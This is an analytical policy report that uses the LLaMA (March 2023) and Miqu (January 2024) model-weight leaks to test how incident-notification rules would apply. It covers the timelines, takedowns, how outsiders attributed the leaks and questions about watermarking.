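# The LLaMA and Miqu leaks as tests of rules for reporting lost AI model weights

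## Model weights and the parts of a notification rule

In the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, the weights of two large language models, the learned numbers that make up the trained systems, spread beyond the people the developers had allowed to hold them. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and copies reached the open internet in March 2023. Miqu came from the French company Mistral, and an employee of one of its early-access customers leaked it in January 2024. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, judged that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice, citing press reports on Meta and Mistral.

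Legislators and researchers have written rules that require developers to report some losses of model weights to an authority, most of them after the LLaMA and Miqu leaks. Nuclear and public-health regimes have had comparable duties for longer, but for other dangers. Applying any of these rules to the two leaks is therefore a thought experiment, but a useful one, because a real leak can expose gaps that someone drafting a rule with a burglary in mind will miss.

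### Weights, copies and staged access

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with a very long list of stored numbers, mostly by multiplication and addition. Training adjusts the stored numbers a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, because they determine how much each part of the input counts. RAND uses "weights" for everything the model learns in training, including the "biases", which the model adds rather than multiplies by.

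A model's weights are stored in one file or a few. A model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 20 gigabytes. Rounding every weight to half a byte shrinks the model to about 5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The result, called a quantised copy, runs on cheaper hardware. It is unclear whether a rule about "the weights" covers such a copy, since almost none of its numbers exactly match those the developer stored.

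The file is worth protecting because it is much cheaper to use than to make. RAND quotes reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever obtains the weights avoids that expense. They still need the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which they may be able to infer from the weights. They also need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

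Nobody can recall a weights file once others have copied it. The copy is complete and runs on the holder's own machine without needing to contact the developer. A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, revoke accounts, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company loses these powers over any downloaded copy. The new holder can train the model further, remove its safety mechanisms and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls open release of weights irreversible for this reason. Both works are about deliberate release, but the point also applies to a leak because the file is the same.

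Some control survives, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places most of it with the platforms that distribute models and the firms that deploy them. But deleting a file from a platform removes only one place to download it, and the copies on other people's disks remain. A duty to report lost weights therefore can't sensibly aim at getting them back. At best, a notice lets an authority warn other holders of the same model, prepare for misuse, or ask how the file got out while people still remember.

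Before they leaked, LLaMA and Miqu were neither open to everyone nor fully secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes release options ranging from models that outsiders cannot use, through models they can use over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, to models whose weights anyone may download. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes downloads that are open to all from "gated" downloads, where the developer decides who gets the file.

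To get weights through a gate, a researcher usually applies with a name, an institution and a purpose, and accepts a licence that forbids passing the weights on. The developer checks the application and sends a download link. A business partner signs a contract instead and receives a copy to test or to run for its own customers. In a staged release, the developer may give more people access if the early stages go well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* credits this approach with letting developers and defenders monitor uptake at each step. They can do so only while no holder passes the weights on. The licence binds the person who accepted it but doesn't physically prevent copying, so the weights are about as safe as they are with the least careful holder.

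### The five parts, and an invented leak

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It distinguishes reporting from information sharing (a standing exchange among companies, researchers and governments) and from incident response (containing the damage). Only reporting is relevant to the two leaks, and a rule that requires it has five parts.

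An invented case shows the parts of a notification rule. A company called Alder licenses a model to forty university laboratories. The law in Alder's country requires developers to report any "unauthorised disclosure of model weights" to the national AI office within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. On Friday at 09:00, a student at one of the laboratories posts the weights on a public forum. On Monday at 10:00, a journalist writes to Alder about the post. On Tuesday at 16:00, Alder's engineers confirm that the posted file matches their own. At noon on the following Friday, Alder issues a statement.

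| Part | What it settles | Alder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event a developer must report | Unauthorised disclosure of weights |
| Awareness | When the clock starts | Posting, journalist's message, file match or public statement |
| Deadline | How long the developer has | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Who must receive the notice | The national AI office |
| Content | What the notice must include | The version lost, the likely route, the steps taken |

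Suppose Alder sends its notice on Thursday at 15:00. Whether the notice is late depends on what "aware" means. If the deadline runs from the posting, the notice is more than three days late. If it runs from the journalist's message, the notice is five hours late. If it runs from when the engineers confirmed the match, the notice is a day early.

European data protection law has all five parts and has been used for years, so it is a good model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that controls personal data to notify the supervisory authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) define "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident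 has compromised personal data. An organisation that first learns of a possible breach from a newspaper does not count as aware during a short initial investigation. If it does not begin investigating promptly, however, the authority can treat the delay as a failure to notify. Under this approach, Alder's reporting period starts on Tuesday afternoon, provided that its engineers began investigating on Monday.

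Rules about AI differ most in their trigger. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that most policy definitions of an AI incident require harm that has already happened, while some broader definitions include events that could have led to harm. Harm-based definitions fit weight leaks badly because the developer knows on the first day that it has lost the file, but may never learn what anyone did with it. Many AI laws also restrict the trigger to large models, often defined by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), so a leak of a smaller model can fall outside a rule regardless of how it happened.

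The Forum wants narrow, specific triggers because it argues that broad ones produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. Its members are among the companies that would have to report, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the concern is reasonable for incidents in general, though weaker for leaked weights, since a developer is unlikely to lose a flagship model often.

Reporting deadlines vary widely. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises a US government review of cyber-security rules in which the time allowed ranged from one hour to 60 days after the end of an incident. Counting from the end makes sense for an intrusion that someone can shut down, but almost no sense for leaked weights, because the copies never stop existing. The Forum also warns that a short deadline yields unreliable reports if the notice must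 already explain the root cause. The GDPR addresses this problem by letting an organisation send the required information in phases.

Under the GDPR, a breach notice covers the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, a contact, the likely consequences and the measures taken. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a standard template for AI incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its components include the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected. An authority dealing with lost weights would also want to know, for example, which version got out, whether it had been through safety training, and who else holds a copy.

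Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, divide a reporting duty a little differently, into an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that nobody can enforce a duty that lacks any one of these. Half of their sample had no duty to report serious AI incidents, and most of the operative provisions they found named a body to report to but left the trigger or the timeframe undefined. The five parts leave out the consequence because it doesn't affect whether a rule covers a given leak, though it does affect whether a developer obeys.

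### Four ways to lose a file

Alder's weights could have ended up on the same forum by several routes, and the route can decide whether a rule applies.

Theft by intrusion means that an outsider breaks into a computer system and copies the file. Exfiltration means moving weights out of the developer's own systems without permission, whether by an intruder or by an employee with a valid password. Unauthorised redistribution means that someone who lawfully received a copy passes it on without the right to do so, as Alder's student did. An accidental release happens without anyone intending it, for example when an engineer leaves a storage folder open to the public.

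Theft and exfiltration overlap. An intruder who copies the file from Alder's servers commits both, while one who copies it from one of the forty laboratories commits only theft, because the file was not taken out of the developer's systems. The student has done neither, so a law that requires a report of "exfiltration" would, read literally, let Alder stay silent about the student, even though the public ends up with the same file.

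"Unauthorised access" is harder to apply. If it means access to the developer's computers, it doesn't cover the student's posting. It does if it means access to the weights, because Alder never authorised the strangers who download them from the forum. A drafter can avoid the problem by describing the result without specifying how it came about. The GDPR comes close to this. Its definition of a breach covers accidental as well as unlawful loss or disclosure, and the EDPB adds that the cause need not be an attack from outside.

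European legislators have recognised that model weights can be lost in different ways. *Recital 115*, in the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk text), lists accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft separately. However, the list appears in a passage about cybersecurity protection, and the recital's sentence on reporting is about serious incidents.

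Redistribution also complicates the question of when a developer becomes aware of a leak, because the first person to know often works for another organisation. Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data for an organisation must tell it of a breach without undue delay, and the EDPB in principle treats the organisation as aware once it has been told. Unless the law or the licence creates a similar duty for those who receive model weights, an AI developer may first learn of a leak from the press.

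### How to read the rules against the leaks

No AI-specific duty to report such a leak appears to have applied to either company at the time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The Chinese rule dated from August 2023 and concerned illegal content, and the EU's duty had not yet taken effect. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found no concerted US policy effort even to compile AI incidents. *AI incident reporting* (Shaffer Shane) described the lack of a reporting regime as a gap in British regulation.

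This evidence is good but not conclusive. Wei and Heim left security incidents out of their study, and a leak of weights is arguably one. A US executive order of October 2023, issued after the LLaMA leak but before the Miqu leak, also dealt with models whose weights are widely available. General data breach laws were in force during both leaks, though the GDPR would have applied only if a leak had compromised personal data.

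The sections below therefore apply each rule as if it had been in force, first literally and then according to the purpose it appears to serve. Read literally, "exfiltration" does not cover the posting by Alder's student. But if the rule is meant to let an authority know when a capable model has left its developer's control, the posting does fall under it. Purpose is an unreliable guide, since a generous enough reader can make almost any rule cover almost anything. A rule can also have more than one purpose. Wei and Heim distinguish systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies to account, and note that the two call for opposing designs. A developer facing a fine has a better claim to the literal reading than one that only has to share a lesson.

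Awareness has to be assessed differently, because outsiders rarely know what a company knew and when. Two public dates can be used instead. The first is the date the weights were first posted publicly, which is normally the earliest the developer could have learned of the leak from outside, though it might have found signs in its own logs sooner. The second is the date of the developer's first public act or statement, such as a takedown request, by which time it must at least have suspected something. The uncertainty matters only if the two dates lead to different conclusions about whether a notice would have been late, in which case only the company's internal records could settle the question.

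## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and invited researchers to apply for the weights. Six days later an anonymous user posted them on the message board 4chan. No press report from the time suggests that an intruder broke into Meta's systems. Someone with authorized access seems to have released the weights, much as Alder's student posted his laboratory's copy.

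### Meta's terms and the four models

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced models of four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, available under a noncommercial research licence. Meta would decide case by case whether to grant access to academic researchers, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world. It said these terms were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

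Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, those Meta approved were emailed a signed link, which they pasted into a short script that downloaded the files. A signed link includes the authorization to download, so the server will send the files to anyone who has the link, whether or not Meta approved them.

It is unclear how thoroughly Meta vetted applicants. The Decoder relayed many Reddit comments saying that Meta had given access without much questioning, but this is hearsay. Other people complained on Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that the terms excluded independent researchers. On 1 March, one user there asked whether Meta had approved anybody yet. By the early hours of 2 March UTC, at least one approved user was asking for help with a failed download. The leak came about half a day later, so Meta's access restrictions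 may have prevented a leak for only a day or two after it started sending out download links.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the models' exact sizes as 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters. Meta's download script labelled the third model 30B, which is why press reports vary between 30 and 33 billion. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Training the largest took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips.

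*LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models* made the main claim that the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had published in 2020, on most benchmarks. It also called the 65-billion-parameter model competitive with the best models, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. The paper's tables support the first claim, though some of the margins are small. Seven of the common-sense reasoning tests include a score for GPT-3, and the 13-billion model beat it on five of them. It led by 78.1 to 60.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only by 79.2 to 78.9 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest ending to a passage. The smallest LLaMA beat GPT-3 on only two of the seven. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* therefore overstated the results when it reported that even the smallest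 version beat GPT-3.

The 13-billion-parameter model's size mattered as much as its scores. Touvron and colleagues reported that it ran on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, so a determined hobbyist could run a model that performed at GPT-3's level. LLaMA was still a raw text predictor. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* warned that Meta had not tuned it for conversation and compared it to an unfurnished apartment block.

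### The posting of 2 March

Press accounts differ on the day of the leak. The Verge dated it to 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dated it to "Friday", also 3 March. Analytics India Magazine reported that a user called "llamanon" posted the weights in a thread about chatbots on 4chan's technology board at around 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, 2 March (about 16:15 UTC).

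Time zones don't explain the difference, because at 16:15 UTC it was still Thursday morning across the mainland United States. According to a GitHub timestamp, somebody filed a request on Meta's LLaMA page at 23:05 UTC on 2 March, titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", so the torrent must already have existed that Thursday. The news probably reached most people on Friday. The exact hour comes only from Analytics India Magazine, but it is consistent with the GitHub record.

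A torrent is a small file that describes a large download piece by piece. People who want the download fetch pieces from one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. The download still depends on somebody with a full copy staying online. On the evening of 3 March, a user on Meta's page complained that nobody seemed to be sharing a full copy.

The GitHub request, made on Meta's own project page, was a "pull request", a proposed edit that the project's owner can accept or reject. Its author wanted Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official documentation, and included the address of Meta's application form, apparently to mock it. At least one more request followed. Analytics India Magazine described one with a torrent of an alternative set of weights, and a request of 4 March pointed to copies on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models.

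### Presser's account

The fullest first-hand account comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes as shawwn. The Verge interviewed him on 6 March, and he posted the transcript. The account below is his own. He was proud of his part in spreading the model, and nobody else can vouch for what happened on his computer, though Meta's later copyright notice confirms that his download page existed.

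Presser started downloading the torrent, but it was going to take more than 16 hours, so he grew impatient and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link. He believed Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had left it in the torrent by accident. He used it to download the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, and was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour. At that speed the full set takes about 18 minutes, which is consistent with his account. He announced the link on Twitter and put a script that used it on GitHub, so for a short while strangers could download LLaMA directly from Meta.

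The link stopped working within two hours, at around 2 a.m. US Central time (08:00 UTC). The dates on Presser's page suggest that this was on 4 or 5 March. Presser assumed that Meta had shut the link off, which, if so, was the company's first visible reaction to the leak. But for LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, Meta told users that download links expired after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. The leaker's link had evidently lasted longer than 24 hours, since the torrent had been up for at least a day and a half, but a limit on downloads could still have cut it off without anyone at Meta noticing.

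Presser was at a party when the link stopped working. He went down to his basement and spent 90 minutes copying everything to R2, a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare. R2 did not charge for outgoing data. Most hosts do, so letting many people download a large model can cost thousands of dollars. He then pointed his script at the new copy. By 6 March his announcement had more than 140,000 views, and he assumed, without having a count, that thousands of people had downloaded the files.

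The torrent that Presser used contained all four sizes of LLaMA, although Analytics India Magazine mentioned only the 7-billion and 65-billion versions. The file list on shawwn's download page includes all four and gives a total of about 235 billion bytes. When Presser opened the torrent on top of his finished copy, his software began sharing it immediately, which it does only if the files match the torrent's checksums (short fingerprints of the data). The total size also fits four models. Together they contain 117.4 billion numbers, which take up 235 billion bytes at two bytes each, while the smallest and largest alone would take up about 144 billion. According to The Verge, the machine-learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched, so the leak was genuine.

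### The leaker

The press reports identify the leaker only by the username llamanon. Presser did not think that llamanon worked for Meta. He guessed that Meta had generated a separate link for each approved applicant, and said he would be shocked if the company did not go through its list to find the link in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine described the same slip as leaving in a "unique identifier code" that Meta had put in the model to catch leakers. Presser's explanation is simpler, and it is better supported because he used the link. Di Ferrante's comparison is also evidence against a mark hidden in the weights. If Meta had marked each recipient's copy differently, the leaked files should not have matched the official ones exactly, though The Verge does not explain how close a match he checked for.

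Even a successful trace would identify only the applicant who received the link. That person may have been llamanon, or may have passed the link to llamanon or lost control of it. The most natural reading is that an approved researcher shared the files, which is unauthorised redistribution. But Meta's spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could describe people who obtained the weights by lying on the form. It isn't clear that a person who gets a file by deception has received it lawfully, so a rule that separates theft from redistribution might classify such a case as either.

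### Takedowns and public statements

On 6 March, four days after the posting, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies from its site, and Hugging Face complied. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted a notice in which Meta called one copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Vice attributed the notice to GitHub staff, but it more likely came from Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, posted it and it referred to a "published model". Delangue also warned users not to upload LLaMA's weights.

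Meta had given Vice a statement by 7 March, since Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* had picked up Vice's article by then. The spokesperson did not deny the leak and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the leaked files were authentic or where they had come from. Yet it had already demanded that a website remove the same model as its own property, which makes little sense unless it believed the files were real. Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

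Two weeks later, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's page and take action against the account holder. The firm OpSec Online sent the notice, dated 20 March, on Meta's behalf under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law under which websites remove material when a copyright owner complains. Other users had copied the page into their own projects, and Meta's agent alleged that all or most of these copies infringed too. GitHub processed the notice on 21 March against the whole network of 403 repositories.

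These repositories held a script for finding the weights. The notice to GitHub could not remove Presser's copy of the weights, which was on Cloudflare's servers, or the torrent, which was on its users' own computers. The notice's legal basis was also open to argument. On 4 March a user on Meta's page had already claimed that US copyright law does not protect a neural network's weights. For reporting, it matters more that Meta sent these notices to private companies. The DMCA let Meta get pages taken down quickly without involving a public authority.

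### When Meta can be shown to have known

| Time (UTC) | Event | What it implies about Meta's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, about 16:15 | llamanon posts the torrent on 4chan | The earliest likely moment for a warning from outside |
| 2 March, 23:05 | A user asks Meta to add the torrent to its GitHub page | Meta could have known, but nothing shows that staff read the request that day |
| 4 or 5 March, about 08:00 | The leaker's download link stops working | Meta probably knew, unless the link expired automatically |
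| 6 March | Meta requests takedowns on Hugging Face | Meta knew |
| 7 March at the latest | Meta gives Vice a statement | Meta knew and was answering the press |
| 20 March | Meta sends its copyright notice to GitHub | Meta was still pursuing copies 18 days after the posting |

Meta's first confirmed public act therefore came about four days after the first public posting. The company probably knew of the leak before 6 March, because it would have needed time to find copies, check them and prepare a legal request. The two pull requests were on a page that Meta's developers maintained, but a request waiting for review is weak evidence of what the company knew, especially over the weekend of 4 and 5 March.

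None of the press reports mentions Meta informing a government. Meta may still have called an agency privately, and a journalist writing in the first week might not have thought to ask.

The first week would also have been a poor time to judge how serious the loss was, because a notice based on early user reports could easily have described the leaked model as weak. Presser recalled a consensus on Twitter that LLaMA performed badly. He blamed the default settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model's word choices too random and did nothing to stop it from repeating itself. After changing them, he thought the model came close to GPT-3.

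### The dispute over the leak

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, warned on Twitter of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his newsletter of 6 March, which CyberScoop quoted, that nobody knew the full capabilities of these models, so each new one in wide circulation was another chance for somebody to discover a dangerous feature. Clark was objecting to letting such models spread before anyone can assess them, whether or not LLaMA itself was dangerous.

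The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, however, pointed out that people had predicted a wave of malicious use for some time, but there did not seem to be any documented cases. They excluded student cheating and error-filled AI journalism, reasoning that the people responsible did not intend harm. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, accepted that there was a real risk of spam, scams and disinformation, but held that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had done significantly more good than harm so far. Di Ferrante added that open systems keep a few companies from being the only ones able to offer complex models.

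The record of earlier models was the best evidence anyone had, but it was not strong. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public, and the lack of much recorded harm from weaker models is only limited evidence about a stronger one. Misuse is also hard to document when the model runs on the user's own machine. Ladish made a prediction but did not estimate how much LLaMA would add to what spammers could already do. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, thought computing power would be the main constraint, since most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version.

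Presser's views were closer to the critics' than his conduct suggests, and his disagreement with Clark was partly about timing. He expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, because he thought using a language model for evil took talent, dedication and time. But he could imagine an automated telephone scam that worked all day, and on shawwn's download page he conceded that open access to such models might become dangerous within ten years.

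Both camps mostly argued about openness, although Meta had not released the weights openly. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to find a middle way and had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the general public but accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it. The Batch saw the same problem but concluded that it would be better to release such models openly, because bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence. It gave the example of a Stanford University team that had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and was holding back the weights while it talked to Meta.

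Meta's access restrictions would not have prevented every unpleasant use even if the model had not leaked. The software engineer Alfredo Ortega, a 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, and according to *Runaway LLaMA*, he said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. Biderman was more worried about future releases. She told The Verge that companies would find it harder to release things to researchers if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology.

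### The senators' letter of 6 June

On 6 June 2023, 96 days after the posting, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They wrote as the two senior members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), and put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, given how little protection it had built into the release, and that it appeared not to have carried out any meaningful risk assessment beforehand.

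The senators acknowledged that open models can help researchers find and fix vulnerabilities, and that centralised control of AI could entrench the largest companies. But they complained that Meta had given up the control a company keeps over a model it hosts, and that criminals would always be able to get LLaMA. They also objected to how readily the model complied with harmful requests. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. The misuse they could cite at that point was modest. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demonstration after it gave false information and troubling responses.

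Blumenthal and Hawley gave Meta until 15 June to answer nine questions. The first two dealt most directly with the leak. The senators asked whether Meta had assessed the risk of the weights reaching unauthorised people, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and which technical and administrative safeguards it had used. They also asked what Meta had done since the release to limit the damage and track copies, and requested any takedown notices as evidence. Other questions covered safety measures during training, policy changes, and alternatives such as letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. The last two concerned Meta's use of its customers' personal data.

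An authority would want much of this in a notice of lost weights, and the senators asked for it more than three months after the posting. If Meta answered the first two questions, its answers would be better evidence of who held the files and how the company responded than anything in the press. But Blumenthal and Hawley did not ask when Meta had learned of the torrent, or whether it had told any public authority.

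## The Miqu leak of January 2024

Miqu appeared without its developer's name, whereas everyone who downloaded LLaMA from 4chan knew that it was Meta's model. Outsiders spent several days guessing where Miqu came from. On 31 January 2024 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was Mistral's and blamed the leak on a customer's employee.

### An unsigned upload

An account called Miqu Dev uploaded three files to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. VentureBeat reported that the upload happened "on or about January 28" and that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan the same day. The change history on the Hugging Face page begins on 26 January, but the first entry only creates the repository, so the weights may have followed a day or two later. Second State, a company that makes software for running language models, wrote around the time of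 Mensch's statement that the release was six days old. This also suggests 25 or 26 January, but the writer may have taken the date from Hugging Face.

The three files contained the same model, quantised (rounded) to different degrees, and took up 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. According to *miqu-1-70b-sf*, the page for a later conversion, the model has 69 billion weights, so the files used roughly 3, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. A copy at the usual 16 bits would have been about 138 gigabytes. One user in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution* thread reported running Miqu without a graphics chip, on a rented server that cost $30 a month, and getting answers to shorter prompts in under a minute. Computing power was a much weaker limit on who could use a quantised copy than Biderman had expected it to be for the largest LLaMA, a model of about the same size.

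Miqu Dev's original description of the model was 17 lines long and survives in Hugging Face's *Create README.md*. In it, Miqu Dev called Miqu the "first model in the potential series", gave the prompt format as "Mistral" and told users which settings not to change, but did not name a developer or a licence.

### How outsiders linked the file to Mistral

The name was one clue. Second State said people commonly guessed that "mi" stood for Mistral and "qu" for quantised. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, suggested the same on LinkedIn but added that nobody knew for sure.

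The prompt format was another clue. A chat model is trained with certain tags around the user's words, and it works best when the software supplies the same tags. Miqu worked with Mistral's tags, but anyone can train a model on them. The label was also only as reliable as Miqu Dev, the anonymous uploader who wrote it.

A user who made further conversions later described a more technical clue on Hugging Face. Llama models represent word order by rotating some of their internal numbers by angles that depend on each word's position, and a setting called theta controls how fast the angles change. Miqu's theta was 1,000,000, while Llama 2 models usually have 10,000. Meta's Code Llama models also had the higher value, but the user noted that the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama came out a few days after Miqu. Miqu was therefore probably not one of the many hobbyist versions of Llama 2, though the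 setting did not show who had made it.

The most suggestive evidence was the wording of Miqu's answers. Dataconomy (2024) reproduced a post of 30 January in which Teortaxes, a user of X, reported that Miqu phrased its answers identically to Mistral Medium, even in Russian. Mistral Medium was then Mistral's best model, and Teortaxes was using it through Perplexity Labs, a website for trying out models. Separately trained models are unlikely to produce the same wording repeatedly. However, a model can also pick up another's phrasing through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the other model's answers. Smol AI's *Model*, a machine-written digest of online discussions, listed distillation among the theories people were discussing, along with a leak and a fine-tuned Llama 2.

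Users also tested Miqu, and their scores attracted most of the attention.

| Test | Task | Miqu's result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | Judge the emotions of characters in a dialogue | 83.5 | N8 Programs, an X user, on 30 January |
| MT-Bench | Answer questions over several turns | Just below Mistral Medium | anton, an X user, on 31 January |
| HumanEval | Write short computer programs | About 61% | anton, on 31 January |
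| German data protection exams | Answer 18 multiple-choice questions | 17 correct | Probably WolframRavenwolf, a Reddit user |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Average over several academic tests | 76.59 | Hugging Face's leaderboard, for a converted copy |

N8 Programs ran EQ-Bench on a home copy of the middle-sized file and announced, in a post that TechBriefly reproduced, that Miqu had beaten Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. The test asks a model to predict how strongly each character in a dialogue feels certain emotions. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) found that scores on the test's 60 questions correlated closely (r = 0.97) with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so a high score suggested a generally capable model. Miqu later scored 75.49 on MMLU, which supports that inference.

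A lead of one or two points on EQ-Bench means little, though. In Hugging Face's *Is the difference really significant?*, a user gave Miqu's score as 82.91 and quoted Paech's figure for the average variation between runs, 2.93%, or about 2.4 points at that score.

Miqu did worse on the German exams than GPT-4, Mistral's own Mixtral and two other models, which answered every question correctly. It also failed to follow an instruction to acknowledge information with "OK". TechBriefly did not name the tester, but the two-round format matches the comparison tests that WolframRavenwolf mentions on Hugging Face, which is why the table includes the word "probably".

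The scores were the weakest clue to Miqu's origin. Miqu scored close to Mistral Medium, but unrelated models can get similar scores, and Miqu did better than Mistral Medium on one test and worse on another. When LLaMA leaked, Di Ferrante could compare the files with an official copy. Nobody outside Mistral and its customers could do that for Miqu because, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in December 2023, Mistral Medium was a closed model that users reached through Mistral's servers. Together, the clues made a good circumstantial case for some connection with Mistral, but distillation could explain the wording, and a distiller would also have had good reason to copy the prompt format.

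Even if an official who found Miqu on 29 January had been certain that it was Mistral's model, they could not have told whether it had leaked or Mistral had released it for publicity. According to VentureBeat, some users suspected that Mistral had covertly released it, while others suspected a rogue employee or customer. The first theory was reasonable, since Mistral had published Mixtral the month before as an 87-gigabyte torrent and had not explained it until three days later.

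### Mensch's statement, claim by claim

Mensch ended most of the speculation with a post on X, where he wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model. If so, the leak was unauthorised redistribution rather than exfiltration from Mistral's systems, although the customer might well consider it exfiltration from its own. No outside evidence confirms his account. Mensch had an obvious reason to prefer it to a story about a break-in at Mistral, but inventing it would have been risky because the early-access customers could have contradicted him.

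He also called the leaked version quantised, which is true of all three files, but his wording leaves unclear who did the rounding. One commenter on Hugging Face claimed, without giving a source, that Mistral had given partners a quantised copy. The claim is plausible, because users repeatedly begged Miqu Dev for the full-precision weights and the account never posted any. The "good unquantized version" that Labonne had praised was the largest of the three files, which a user called 152334H had converted back to a 16-bit format. Such a conversion makes a file bigger but doesn't restore the detail that rounding removed. If Mistral had needed to tell an authority what it had lost, it might truthfully have said that the original weights were still safe.

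Mensch added in brackets that the copy was watermarked. A watermark can identify which customer's copy leaked only if the developer gives each customer a different mark. If every customer had the same mark, it would have shown only that the file was Mistral's. Mistral might, for example, have changed a few chosen weights very slightly in each copy, or trained each copy to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, and recorded which customer had which mark. Its engineers could then have looked for the mark in Miqu Dev's files and matched it to a customer. That would have identified a company but not a person, unless the customer had received a separately marked copy for each employee.

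Mensch did not say which kind of watermark Mistral had used, or whether anyone had checked it. He mentioned the watermark and the employee in the same sentence, but his statement doesn't show that the watermark identified the source. The employee may have confessed, the customer may have come forward, or only one customer may have had that version. A commenter asked whether the leaker had escaped the watermark by quantising the model. Quantising rounds the weights, which can damage a faint watermark, but Mistral could have avoided this by adding the watermark after quantising.

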